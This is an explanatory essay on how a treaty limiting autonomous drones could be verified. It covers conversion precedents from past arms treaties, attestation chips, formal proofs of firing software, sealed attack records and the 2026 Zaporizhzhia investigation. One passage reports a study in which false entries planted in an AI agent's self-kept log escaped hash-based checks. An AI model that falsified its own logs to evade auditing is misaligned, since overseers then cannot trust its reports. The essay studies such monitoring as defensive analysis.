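The Congressional Research Service noted that the INF Treaty did not require observable differences between launchers with different purposes, and thought the United States might find it politically useful to do more to reassure Russia about Aegis Ashore. An observable difference might have worked there. For instance, the interceptor launcher could have had tubes too short for a Tomahawk, but the United States would have had to design a new launcher instead of using the Navy's.

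### Bolted hatches on submarines

New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed strategic missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. A country could meet the limits by destroying weapons or by converting them so that they could no longer be used in a nuclear role. Each side chose its own conversion procedure and had to show the other the result.

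The United States converted 41 B-52H bombers and four missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines, 56 tubes in all. Cutting the tubes out would have been expensive. Technicians reportedly removed the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolted the hatches shut instead. On the bombers, they removed equipment needed to arm nuclear weapons but left the aircraft able to drop conventional ones.

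Russia objected in February 2018, on the day the limits took effect. Its foreign ministry said it could not confirm that the converted tubes and bombers were incapable of nuclear use, and suggested that the United States could reverse the conversions. The United States replied that it had followed the treaty. The two sides never settled the dispute. They extended the treaty in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

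Both governments had a point. A shipyard could undo the bolts it had fastened, but submarines would have to come into port one at a time for the work, and each would need 4 extra missiles to make the reopened tubes useful. Reversal would have taken much longer than retargeting a missile, and monitors would have had some chance of seeing it. But the treaty set no minimum time for reversal, so "incapable" could mean either "incapable as it stands" or "incapable for good". The United States argued from the first meaning and Russia from the second. The Geneva group's phrase "is capable of" has the same ambiguity. A treaty on drones could avoid this dispute by stating the minimum time a reconversion must take.

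### Guns on merchant ships

Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 to limit their fleets. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, cite a costly naval arms race as a primary reason. All five countries also had merchant ships that might carry guns in wartime. Banning these ships was not feasible, so Article XIV instead prohibited peacetime preparations for installing weapons to turn them into warships. The one exception allowed owners to stiffen the decks to take guns of up to six inches.

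The exception let a navy prepare only a weak warship, and a quick conversion is much less alarming if it produces a poor weapon. Britain armed about 50 liners with old six-inch guns during the Second World War. Two German battleships sank one of them, the *Rawalpindi*, in November 1939, less than three months after the war began.

Article XIV applied only to merchant ships, so it did not cover naval auxiliaries. In the 1930s the Japanese navy built several auxiliaries, including the submarine tender *Taigei*, that it had designed from the start for conversion into aircraft carriers. Carriers were subject to a tonnage limit but tenders were not, so Japan could build this latent carrier capacity without counting it against the limit. Japan began converting the *Taigei* in December 1941 and expected the work to take three months. It took almost a year, partly because an American air raid damaged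 the ship in the dockyard.

### Applying the remedies to a drone

None of these agreements concerned autonomy, so the rest is inference. It uses the two-mode drone and the invented force of 2,000 from earlier.

*Counting the potential* would mean treating all 2,000 drones as autonomous once one drone of that model had attacked by itself in a test. Inspectors would not have to read any code. But a SALT-style rule works only if outsiders can recognise the test, and an autonomous attack looks like a supervised one. Counting by model also suits software less well than missiles. A multiple-warhead system built for one missile does not fit every other missile in the arsenal, but an army could test its targeting program on one model of drone and copy it to ten others with compatible computers. The rule would therefore have to be based on hardware, and like the broadest capability ban it would cover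 almost every armed drone with a camera and a suitable computer. Governments might accept a limit on the number of such drones, as they did with missiles, but would be very unlikely to accept a complete ban.

*Making conversion slow* would mean omitting or sealing off some part that autonomous attack requires. Suppose technicians could then convert only 20 drones a day instead of 200. Converting all 2,000 would take 100 days instead of 10. If inspectors came every month and other states needed 60 days to respond, those states would have 10 days to spare. But the first 500 drones would be ready in 25 days, possibly before any inspector arrived. The delay would therefore have to be long enough even for the smallest number of converted drones that mattered. A state could also train extra technicians and stockpile parts, much as Japan stockpiled ships, so the treaty would need to forbid those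 preparations. Some state would certainly make a complaint like Russia's about the bolted hatches.

A milder rule, modeled on the Washington treaty, would permit a weak capability and forbid preparation for a strong one. For example, an army could keep terminal guidance, which steers a drone into a target that a person has chosen, but not install software that finds targets. The Japanese tenders show how an army might evade such a rule. It could develop the complete targeting software and install it on unarmed reconnaissance drones, which a treaty on weapons might not cover, then fit the drones with explosives later.

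*Making conversion visible* looks like the least promising of the remedies for software, because a drone can become autonomous without a visible change such as the addition of bomb-bay doors. A drone without an antenna cannot take orders by radio in flight, as investigators in Zaporizhzhia concluded from the wreckage there, so nobody could supervise it unless it had another link, such as a fibre-optic cable. But a drone with an antenna may also be unsupervised. Inspectors could use a fairing or a painted stripe to identify the drones that a state had declared to be supervised, which could help them plan their visits but would prove nothing about the programs inside.

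If armies refuse the other three, an *unverified pledge* remains, and it would closely resemble the 1994 declaration. States would promise to keep the autonomous mode off, but nobody could check, and each state could switch it on within an hour. Scharre and Lamberth argue that restraint in war depends more on fear of reprisal than on international disapproval, and that clear, simple rules hold better than ambiguous ones. "No attack without a human order" is a simple rule, but a violation would be hard to recognise, and a state can't reciprocate restraint, or punish its absence, if it doesn't know what the other side is doing.

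Blair's objection to detargeting suggests a way to make a pledge more useful. If a missile was launched by accident with no target set, its default settings determined where it went. States that promised to keep autonomous modes off could also adopt the Pentagon's rule that semi-autonomous drones must not choose new targets after losing their link, and extend it to drones that restart or receive a garbled command. This would be no easier for rivals to verify than the original promise, but each army would still have its own reasons to comply, since a drone that attacks by default endangers the troops who launched it.

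## Can a weapon be checked before it is used?

Scharre and Lamberth list four ways to verify limits on military AI, all stronger than a bare pledge. States could let inspectors examine weapons and their software, limit physical features that outsiders can see, set rules for how weapons behave, or restrict the computing hardware that AI needs. Only inspectors would look directly for the difference between a supervised drone and an autonomous one. The main objection to inspection is that the owner can update the software after the inspectors leave.

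### Four ways to check

Inspectors can sometimes identify a weapon without seeing inside it. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from outside, but the INF Treaty banned only the SS-20. According to Fujimoto and Benz's *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), experts told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. AI has no equivalent test, because researchers can explain some of what happens inside a neural network, but not well enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

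Inspectors would therefore have to examine a drone's code, though Mittelsteadt argues that they need to see only a small part of it. He divides a weapon into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret and are assumed to contain AI. The part that releases the weapon is a verification zone. Engineers can separate it from the rest with an air gap, meaning that no wire connects them. They can also add a checkpoint, a short program that passes some messages and blocks others. For example, a checkpoint might let the navigation software send target coordinates but not an order to fire. Inspectors then trace every place a firing order could come from, and if any are in a quarantine zone, the weapon fails the inspection. Mittelsteadt admits that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide this way, so the separation would have to wait for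 new designs.

A treaty could restrict a weapon's physical features instead of its software. Outsiders can observe size, weight, endurance and payload, and owners cannot change them quickly. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of small antipersonnel drones. States could ban all small armed drones, because "dumb" ones are so hard to tell from smart ones. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads.

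Rules on behaviour would cover what a weapon does, whatever software it runs. States might agree on how armed uncrewed ships should act near other ships, much as some proposed limits on bombing would have protected cities without banning bombers. But a drone strike ordered by a person looks the same as an autonomous one unless there is a record of how it happened, and a software update can also change how a weapon behaves.

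*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a rule of this kind for large AI models, such as a ban on carrying out military first strikes. Inspectors could repeat part of the training to confirm that the developer had used the agreed rule. Testing the finished model would not be enough, because current tests cannot measure what a model tends to do and are unlikely to work against an owner who wants to deceive. Repeating the training might work for a language model that advises a headquarters. But in a small attack drone, the instruction to wait for an order is probably ordinary code, so inspectors would learn nothing about that instruction by repeating the training of the drone's image classifier.

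*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains the appeal of controlling hardware. Factories have to make every chip from physical materials that others can count and track, whereas code and trained models cost almost nothing to copy. Scharre and Lamberth cite the example of the United States, which cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips in 2020 by restricting the equipment used to make them. But such controls work only if the weapon needs a chip that few factories can produce, and they would do little about cheap, widely sold computers such as the Jetson Orin.

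### Reports from the drone itself

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that continuous monitoring of software might solve the problem of updates. The best-developed technique for this is attestation, in which a device sends a cryptographic report of the software it is running. A bank might use it to refuse connections from computers that someone has tampered with. Using attestation on armed drones is still a proposal, and the procedure below combines ideas from several sources.

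Attestation relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from records. A hash does not reveal the record's contents, but it changes if any part of the record changes. In Mittelsteadt's example, a standard hash function turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters, and changing one letter of the text would produce a completely different hash.

1. **Agree on a version.** Inspectors examine the drone's control software, compute its hash and keep the hash. They do not need to keep the software.
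2. **Fit a protected chip.** Each drone carries a chip that holds a secret signing key and resists attempts to read or change it. Inspectors record which chip belongs to which drone.
3. **Measure the software at start-up.** A small program in permanent memory hashes the next program before starting it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on up to the targeting software. The protected chip stores the hashes.
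4. **Ask for a report.** Inspectors send the drone a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. The owner cannot reuse an old report, because it would contain the wrong number.
5. **Compare and repeat.** Inspectors check the signature and compare the hashes with the agreed ones. They ask again at times the owner cannot predict.

The start-up chain follows a design in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The chain is necessary because an altered targeting program that reported on itself could send the hash of the approved program. In the chain, an earlier program measures each later one, and the owner cannot easily alter the first program.

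Attestation could make detection much faster. For the hypothetical force of 2,000 drones, daily reports would cut detection time to one day, leaving other states two days to spare, and hourly reports would leave them almost three.

Reports show only that the software is the agreed version, so inspectors must first make sure that this version is harmless. If it contains a dormant mode, its hash will be the same before and after someone turns the mode on. The hash could include the settings, but some of them, such as the route and search area, have to change before every flight. Inspectors would need to be sure that no permitted change could remove the need for an order.

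Legitimate updates are another difficulty, because inspectors would have to check and hash each new version. Mittelsteadt's division of the weapon would help, because inspectors could approve and hash only the firing software, and programmers could change the navigation software as often as they liked.

### What a valid report leaves open

If the protected chip is sound, a valid report shows that the agreed software was on one computer when it last started. It does not show that this computer controls the weapon, because the drone could carry a second computer with its own connection to the trigger. Birkholz and colleagues describe how a machine with several computers can collect a report from each, but inspectors would still have to open the drone to check for computers that had been left out.

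Drones that a state never declared would send no reports. Reports from declared drones also would not reveal a targeting network that sends attack orders without a person's approval. The network's consoles and servers would need attestation too, and armies would guard those more closely than the drones.

Most drones in a depot are switched off and cannot report, so inspectors could ask to start a random selection. A converted drone could not send a valid report unless technicians first restored the old software, so the owner might declare it broken or lost. In peacetime, 500 lost drones would be hard to explain, but an army at war may use up thousands a day, and outsiders would not know how many of them had really flown.

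The owner can also stop cooperating. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss chips that could show that a drone requires a human in the loop. They accept that a state could stop the chips' reports and break its commitment at any moment, but they think the arrangement could still be stable if both sides want it and each can respond in kind. If the reports stopped, rivals would at least have a warning. But in a crisis, an army might also stop them for innocent reasons, such as hiding its drones from an expected attack, so that is when rivals would find the warning hardest to interpret.

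Aarne and Petrie would prefer a chip that refuses to run forbidden software, even after its owner leaves the agreement. To convert the drone, technicians would then have to replace the chip instead of just changing the software. In the invented force, that could raise the breakout time from 10 days to 100. They call the idea "quite speculative" because they do not know how to turn an arms control commitment into a rule that a chip can check, or how to stop an army from swapping the chip in a war. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also treats claims about drones as more speculative than controls on where states deploy their civilian models.

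Both sides would have to trust the chip, too. A government might suspect a hidden weakness in any design a rival had influenced. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the chip together and justify each choice, or that each side could supply its own chip and the device could lock if the chips gave different results. They had data centres in mind, where adding 5% or 10% to the price of expensive equipment might be tolerable. Two protected chips and a sealed case would probably add a much larger percentage to the price of a cheap attack drone.

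Inspectors could take some finished chips apart to look for tampering. If they test each chip with probability p, and someone has compromised n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Aarne and Petrie's example, testing one chip in a thousand would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. With 500 compromised chips, enough for a militarily useful part of the invented force, the chance falls to 39%. Testing one chip in a hundred would raise that chance to over 99%, and would use up only about 20 chips from a production run of 2,000. The calculation assumes that the laboratory recognises any compromised chip it tests.

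### Why armies would object

A rival would learn more from regular reports than whether drones were supervised. Daley warns that even summary reports from AI laboratories could reveal the rhythm of their experiments. Drone reports could reveal how many drones work, when units switch them on and how often programmers change the software. If the software version changed shortly after the rival introduced a new jammer, the rival could guess that engineers had found a way to counter it.

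Letting inspectors read the code is riskier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes most software as full of bugs that AI can now easily find and exploit. A rival who obtained the firing software could search it for a way to block an attack. Mittelsteadt accepted in 2021 that inspection might weaken cybersecurity somewhat, and better AI has probably increased that risk since.

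He also proposed a way to detect changes without access to the code. Computers give off faint electromagnetic emissions, called Van Eck radiation, that depend on the instructions they are running. A sensor on the drone could record the normal pattern and signal any departure from it. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, a nearly identical method detected malware more than 99% of the time. But the emissions also change as circuits wear out and when radar or jamming equipment is nearby. Combat drones often face both conditions, so the method might be more reliable in a depot.

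A chip that can block software from running would worry commanders most. They would want to know who could approve an emergency update during a war, and whether an enemy could trigger the block. An American court has already accepted that a domestic supplier's influence over its AI models is a security risk, and a rival state would have some influence over this chip.

### Can a proof rule out a hidden trigger?

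Inspectors who test a drone can try only some of the conditions it might meet, so they could miss a hidden rule that permits an attack when jamming cuts the radio link. Formal verification could find that rule, because it covers every possible input. Engineers write a specification, which states exactly what the program must do, and construct a mathematical proof that the program always does it. Another program then checks each step of the proof.

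For a drone, a simple specification might be

F(t) ≤ O(t)

F(t) is the number of times the software has sent the firing signal by time t, and O(t) is the number of valid orders it has received from the operator by then. The proof would have to show that F(t) ≤ O(t) at all times and for every input. With the hidden jamming rule, F could reach 1 while O was still 0, so the proof would fail. Engineers could write the proof without understanding the neural network that recognises targets. They would assume that the network might produce any output, and prove that the firing software ignores it unless an order has arrived.

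Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. Proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents now write proofs better than systems built for the purpose.

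This work would suit arms control for two reasons. Claude's proofs are about compiled code, the form in which a processor runs a program, so an inspector could apply them to the code installed on the drone. Rivals also don't need to trust the AI that wrote a proof, or the government that supplied it, because they can run the checker themselves. A firing program could be much shorter than many of the libraries if engineers kept it separate from the drone's other software.

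The results so far are narrower than a treaty would need. Claude proved that test programs built from the libraries would finish without a crash or a memory error. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and apply to inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Nobody appears to have published a proof that an armed drone's software cannot fire without an order.

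Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove. For example, the drone specification above counts orders, so a drone could save an order to attack a tank and use it an hour later to attack a bus, and the proof would still be correct. Engineers could add that an order expires after 30 seconds and applies only to the target the operator marked. The time limit is easy to express in mathematics, but the target limit is harder because the drone's own image software has to judge whether the object now in front of the camera is the one the operator marked.

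The specification also leaves open whether a person or a program at the control station sent the order. The proof does not cover anything outside the mathematical model, such as a second wire to the detonator.

Above all, a proof about one program does not apply to any software the owner later installs in its place. Inspectors would need attestation to show that the drone is running the program with the proven property. They would also have to look inside the drone to confirm that nothing else can fire it.

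Inspectors would still need to see the code, or trust somebody who had. Scharre and Lamberth hope that future methods will let inspectors verify software without learning its secrets. One candidate is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing a statement is true while revealing almost nothing else. In principle, an army could use one to show that the program with a given hash satisfies the specification. None of the proposals for AI agreements described here demonstrates this on a weapon, and Daley cautions that such a method limits leaks only under stated assumptions.

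### Making conversion slower

A treaty could also make conversion harder. The table shows how long converting the invented force of 2,000 drones would take under each of four measures. As before, technicians can install software on 200 drones a day but alter the hardware of only 20. The times are inferences from those invented rates.

| Measure | Main military cost | Time to convert or rebuild the force | What inspectors would check |
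|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firing circuit with an operator's key | Jamming can block the order | 100 days by altering the drones, perhaps 10 by altering the consoles | Wiring in a sample of drones, and every console |
| No processor able to recognise targets | Loss of most terminal guidance | 100 days, or 10 if the drones have a socket for a computer | Circuit boards in a sample of drones |
| Limit on armed drones per operator | More people for each attack | 10 days, as before | Numbers of drones, consoles and trained operators |
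| Ban on the whole class | Loss of the weapon | Hours to months, depending on industry | Whether any drone of that class is armed |

**A separate firing circuit** would sit between the drone's main computer and the detonator or weapon release. For each attack, the circuit sends a random number to the operator's console. The operator inserts a physical key and presses a button, the key signs the number, and the circuit allows one attack. The main computer can find and follow targets but cannot produce the signature needed to attack. The nearest published idea is Mittelsteadt's air gap, and the rest of this design is an inference.

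Technicians could get round the circuit by replacing it on every drone, which would take 100 days. It might be faster to alter the consoles so that a computer could use the keys. If each console controls ten drones, there are 200 consoles, and altering 20 a day would take 10 days. A treaty would therefore have to protect the keys as carefully as the drones, for example by sealing each key in a unit with a button for a person to press, although somebody could still build a machine to press it.

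The main drawback is that jamming could block the operator's approval. The operator might approve the attack before the drone reaches the jammed area, and the circuit could stay open for 30 seconds. A drone flying at 25 metres a second would cover 750 metres in that time, more than the distance terminal guidance usually covers. But the software could switch targets during those 30 seconds. A shorter window would reduce that danger but make more attacks fail.

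Of the four measures, this one seems to offer the most benefit for the burden it imposes. The army could still change and hide most of its software, and inspectors would have a small, fixed object to examine. The firing program would also be among the easiest on the drone to prove correct.

Removing the processor would be a cruder solution. Inspectors could look for specialised AI chips, but Mittelsteadt warns that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone, so they would have to measure how much computing a circuit board could do. A limit low enough to prevent autonomy would probably also rule out most terminal guidance, and armies that have watched jamming defeat their drones would be very reluctant to give that up. The limit also wouldn't stop a computer on the ground from watching the drone's video and flying it by radio.

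The delay depends on preparations that are hard to see. At $300 each, 2,000 small computers would cost $600,000, and a state could say it had bought them for robots. If the drones already had a suitable socket, fitting a computer might take no longer than installing software. Inspectors would therefore need to look for empty sockets, spare wiring and unused capacity in the power supply, as well as forbidden chips.

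Inspectors can look for physical changes by checking a sample of weapons. If a state has altered 500 of its 2,000 drones, opening ten at random gives a 94% chance of finding at least one altered drone. If it has altered only 100, inspectors have to open nearly 60 for a 95% chance. Visits must also be frequent enough to leave time for a response. The first 500 drones would be ready in 25 days. With fortnightly visits and a seven-day response, that would leave four days to spare.

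**A limit on drones per operator** would make conversion less useful, but would not slow it. An army with one operator for every 100 drones could suddenly use far more of them at once if they became autonomous. With one operator for every five, it would still gain faster reactions and resistance to jamming, but the number of drones it could use at once would grow much less. At that ratio, the invented force would need 400 operators.

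It is unclear which drones a per-operator limit should count. Ukraine uses at least 200,000 drones a month, so a limit of five per operator applied to a month's supply would require at least 40,000 operators, each flying one drone about every six days. A limit on drones in the air at the same time would make more military sense, but inspectors could check it only by watching operations. In peacetime they could count consoles and look at training records, but a state could evade the rule by listing people who had barely flown as operators.

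**A ban on a whole class** of weapons is the simplest measure to check because inspectors don't have to read any software. One armed drone of the banned kind proves a violation, though finding it may be difficult because small drones fit in any warehouse. The ban would severely weaken an army like Ukraine's or Russia's, which carries out most of its strikes with drones.

The time a ban gains depends on what remains legal. A country without a drone industry might need months to build an armed force, while one with large civilian factories could make 2,000 drones in hours and would then only need to arm them. Aarne and Petrie raise this problem for a milder measure, an agreement not to build up huge numbers of military drones. They think outsiders could verify such a limit fairly well without special chips, but they ask how anyone could stop a large civilian fleet from quickly becoming a military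 one.

States may find it easier to give up a weapon they do not yet depend on. Scharre and Lamberth make this point about new technologies in general, though they add that governments may refuse to give up something whose value they cannot yet judge. In late 2026, large swarms of small antipersonnel drones might still be new enough for a ban, but FPV drones are not.

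## Can human control be proved after an attack?

A drone with a dormant autonomous mode violates a ban on use only when it attacks by itself. In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking attacks instead of weapons. Even if inspectors could not rule out an autonomous option in the software, an army could keep a protected record of each attack, which outsiders could later use to check whether a person had given the order. Gubrud made the same argument to diplomats in Geneva in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014). He wrote that verifying a requirement for human control of each attack might be practical even if verifying a ban on the weapons themselves was not.

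Gubrud and Altmann did not think it enough for someone to watch software choose the targets, so the record has to show that a human was in the loop. They would exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells, because people react too slowly, but would still want records of their use.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose an operator uses a drone to fire a missile at a truck, and the drone then flies home. The steps below follow the 2013 scheme and Altmann's 2024 version of it, but the times are invented.

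1. At 14:02:10.0 the truck appears on the operator's screen. The control station stores everything the operator sees, along with a second video of the operator's hands and the console.
2. At 14:02:31.0 the operator marks the truck, and at 14:02:38.4 orders the attack. The station stores both commands, with codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. These codes might be on physical keys without which the weapon will not work.
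3. A "glass box" on the console notes the time of the order. The name contrasts with "black box", because the design of its hardware and software would be public.
4. At 14:02:39.1 the drone launches its missile. A second glass box, on the drone, notes the time of the launch and stores a hash of the drone's own data.
5. At 14:02:42.0 the console's record of the attack ends. The console's glass box stores a hash of it together with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier". The army keeps the record itself.
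6. At 14:02:42.5 the identifier reaches the drone by radio, and the drone's glass box stores it. This shows that the drone was in contact with that console.
7. Three weeks later, inspectors from a treaty body download the data from both glass boxes and check that the boxes still work. Seven months after the attack, the treaty body asks for the record, computes its hash and compares it with the stored one.

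Until the last step, the treaty body has only hashes and times. A rival who broke into its database could learn from the times how many attacks each console had ordered and when. Gubrud and Altmann write that an intruder would find only "strings of gibberish", which is true of the hashes but not of the times.

Inspectors could hardly visit control stations at the front during a war. Altmann suggests that the stations could instead send their codes to a national server, and the treaty body would download them from there over a secure channel.

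### How the codes expose a false record

The table compares the lawful attack with three violations.

| Case | Order at the console | Launch from the drone | Console's identifier on the drone | Hash of the record supplied later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person ordered the attack | 14:02:38.4 | 14:02:39.1 | Present | Matches |
| The order came after the shot | 14:02:41.0 | 14:02:39.1 | Present | Matches |
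| No console took part | None | 14:02:39.1 | Missing | No record to check |
| Someone edited the record later | 14:02:38.4 | 14:02:39.1 | Present | Differs |

In the second row, the drone fired by itself and somebody pressed the button 1.9 seconds later to cover it up. The record is genuine, but the order came too late to have caused the launch. In the third row, the army might offer the record of some other attack, but that record's identifier would not be in the drone. In the last row, someone may have removed a bus from the video, so the hash no longer matches.

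The time check needs accurate clocks. In the lawful attack, the launch comes only 0.7 seconds after the order. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by more than that in a day, so an honest army could appear to have fired before the order. The two boxes would have to compare clocks whenever they were in contact, and the treaty would need an agreed margin of error. Neither version of the scheme specifies one.

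A computer could check the times and identifiers of every attack, but people would have to watch the videos, so the treaty body could examine only some of them. Altmann would let it choose which ones at random or in response to a specific suspicion. Suppose an army makes 200,000 attacks in a month and has faked the records of 500. A random sample of 1,000 would have a 92% chance of including at least one fake, though the inspectors would still have to recognise it.

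### What a valid record leaves open

Recognising a fake could be very hard, because a hash protects a record only from the moment the glass box computes it. If a program chose the truck and sent the order through the console at 14:02:38.4, the times, the identifier and the hash would all appear valid. The army would also need a convincing video of an operator's hands, but it could film someone pressing the button on cue. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and claim only that the evidence would be hard to forge.

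A test on AI agents illustrates the weakness of records that an inspected party keeps about itself. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports that researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in a log kept by an agent's own software. Linking the log's entries with hashes exposed none of the 28, while a separate log kept outside that software exposed them all. The army owns the console's cameras, so their record resembles the agent's own log. The drone's glass box could be more like the separate log if it had its own sensor to detect a launch. Gubrud and Altmann would also allow the box to rely on a signal from the weapon, but a dishonest army could suppress that signal.

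Inspectors must also be able to trust the boxes, which the army holds for weeks. A public design does not prove that a particular box follows it. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), authenticating monitoring equipment is still an open problem in nuclear arms control. The inspected country, for its part, worries that the equipment might store or transmit its secrets.

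Unregistered weapons are a larger gap. The scheme requires a state to register all its remotely operated weapons, but a state could leave some off the list and not fit them with glass boxes. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* includes a short proof of the general problem. If the inspected party leaves out a forbidden action, the entries it does submit are unchanged and still pass every check.

The treaty body would therefore need outside evidence, such as a wreck without a glass box or a reported strike that matches no identifier. Matching strikes to identifiers would be difficult in a big war. If an army used 200,000 drones in a month and each made one attack, its consoles would issue nearly five identifiers a minute. The army could then present the record of a lawful strike as the record of an unlawful one that happened at about the same time. Gubrud mentions that the codes could also tie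 each record to a place, which would make such a swap much harder.

A genuine order also does not show that the operator understood the scene. Inspectors can get some evidence of this from the record, which shows the pictures the operator saw and how long the operator had to look at them. In the example, the truck was on the screen for 28 seconds before the order. If another operator had approved 300 targets and taken no more than a second on each, inspectors could tell from the records that the approvals were a formality. But they could not tell what an operator was thinking, or whether a colleague had already identified the truck by radio.

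A second source of information about each target would give inspectors more to check. The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill by Representative Don Beyer, would require operators, for five years, to verify each target with a source or data that AI had not generated alone. The bill exempts missile defences.

### Drones that explode and links that fail

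An FPV attack drone usually destroys itself and its glass box. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This saves the evidence but makes it less independent, because the army controls the station and could invent the drone's half of the record. A protected chip on the drone could sign the data before the drone sends it, much as in attestation. Altmann says rules for self-destructing weapons still have to be worked out.

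He expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. That is plausible for a large drone that flies for years, but less so for a cheap one that flies once.

Jamming can make a human-ordered attack look suspicious. In the example, the identifier reaches the drone 3.4 seconds after the launch. If jamming began during those seconds, the console would have a record of the order, but the drone would have no proof of receiving it. A dishonest army could create the same pattern by issuing an order from a console around the time of each autonomous attack and blaming the enemy's jammers. Much of the ambiguity would disappear if the order carried a short code that the drone had to store before firing. This suggestion is an inference, not part of the published scheme.

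If the link fails before anyone has chosen a target, there is no order to record. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that in that case only the inputs from before launch remain relevant to liability, and that nobody can verify afterwards what the drone saw or targeted. The second claim holds for many drones that explode, but it is too strong for a drone that returns with its recordings or a wreck whose memory survives.

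*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a way to at least protect those inputs. A commander's approval of a mission plan would become a cryptographically sealed legal document, which a registry would link to the machine before it acts. The paper's example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. For an armed drone, the seal could prove what area, time and kinds of target a commander had approved, but the drone would still have chosen the particular truck to attack.

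### Waiting for the records

Altmann rejects live monitoring of attacks because it could hamper military operations and help the enemy. The treaty body would instead wait until the information no longer mattered to the fighting. He thinks this could take months, but probably not much more than a year.

Records could be altered or lost in that time. A hash exposes changes but cannot restore a deleted file, and an army could say, sometimes truthfully, that a missile had destroyed the server. The treaty would have to require copies in several places and specify how many missing records count as a violation.

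The glass boxes also need protection during the wait, at least until inspectors download their contents. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) describes a technique for civilian robots that would suit this purpose. A security chip seals each log entry with part of a secret key and then destroys that part, while the auditor keeps a complete copy of the key. Someone with full control of the robot can still alter the log but cannot reseal the old entries, so the auditor will notice the change. This works only if nobody can extract the key from the chip.

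### Evidence from outside the army

An army might refuse to hand over its records, or never join the treaty. Kallenborn looks for evidence that outsiders could gather without the army's help, during an attack or afterwards. He proposes several signs, each of which also has innocent explanations.

Speed is the most obvious sign of autonomy. If a drone dives at a vehicle half a second after the vehicle leaves a garage, it probably did not wait for a person's approval, and suitable sensors might record the timing. But the operator may have marked the vehicle earlier through another drone's camera, and terminal guidance may then have steered the drone to it. A state could also hide its drones' autonomy by programming each one to wait a few seconds before attacking. The drones would respond more slowly but could still attack through jamming.

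A large number of drones can also be suspicious, because one person cannot guide many at once. Suppose 120 drones hit their targets within a minute, and each needs 30 seconds of an operator's undivided attention. The attack would need at least 60 operators. That would be strong evidence against a unit with 20 operators, but not against one with 100. Kallenborn gives another innocent explanation, that the drones may be following GPS routes people programmed beforehand. He thinks a large group adapting to unexpected events would be more telling, though software that only keeps drones from colliding could produce some of the same behaviour.

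Captured drones may contain flight logs, images and code. Kallenborn considers a drone that apparently cannot receive remote commands to be strong evidence of autonomy. But such a drone may have flown to fixed coordinates like a cruise missile, or lost its antenna in the crash. An AI chip is weaker evidence, since a supervised drone may use one for terminal guidance. The parts and software of commercial drones are often already known. Military drones are likely to be harder to examine, and may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

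Intelligence on orders, training and doctrine could show what an army meant to do. An intercepted order to switch on an autonomous mode would be better evidence than any recovered chip. But officers discuss plans they never carry out, and crews who train to fight without a radio link may only be practising with terminal guidance. A government may also be unwilling to publish an intercept that would reveal how it gathers intelligence.

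### What investigators found in Zaporizhzhia

The investigation of the July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia is the closest thing to a real test of these methods. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. The finding relied on a combination of signs: no antennas, no radio signals from the group, an onboard computer, and code that listed types of target.

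The computer alone would have proved little. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it was a Jetson Orin, but Ukrainian intelligence had found the same module in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The drone's module also held images of the terrain, and Meduza explains that the drone could use these to stay on course. Most proposed bans would allow this kind of navigation. Tracing the purchase did not help much either. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the module is not on sale in Russia but is available through resellers, and Nvidia said it could not track each one.

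The unencrypted code was the most informative evidence, but the lack of antennas and radio signals suggested that no person had approved the final target. If the same drone had carried an antenna and an encrypted computer, investigators might have been unable to tell it from a supervised one. Even with such informative wreckage, the findings took seven weeks after the strike to become public.

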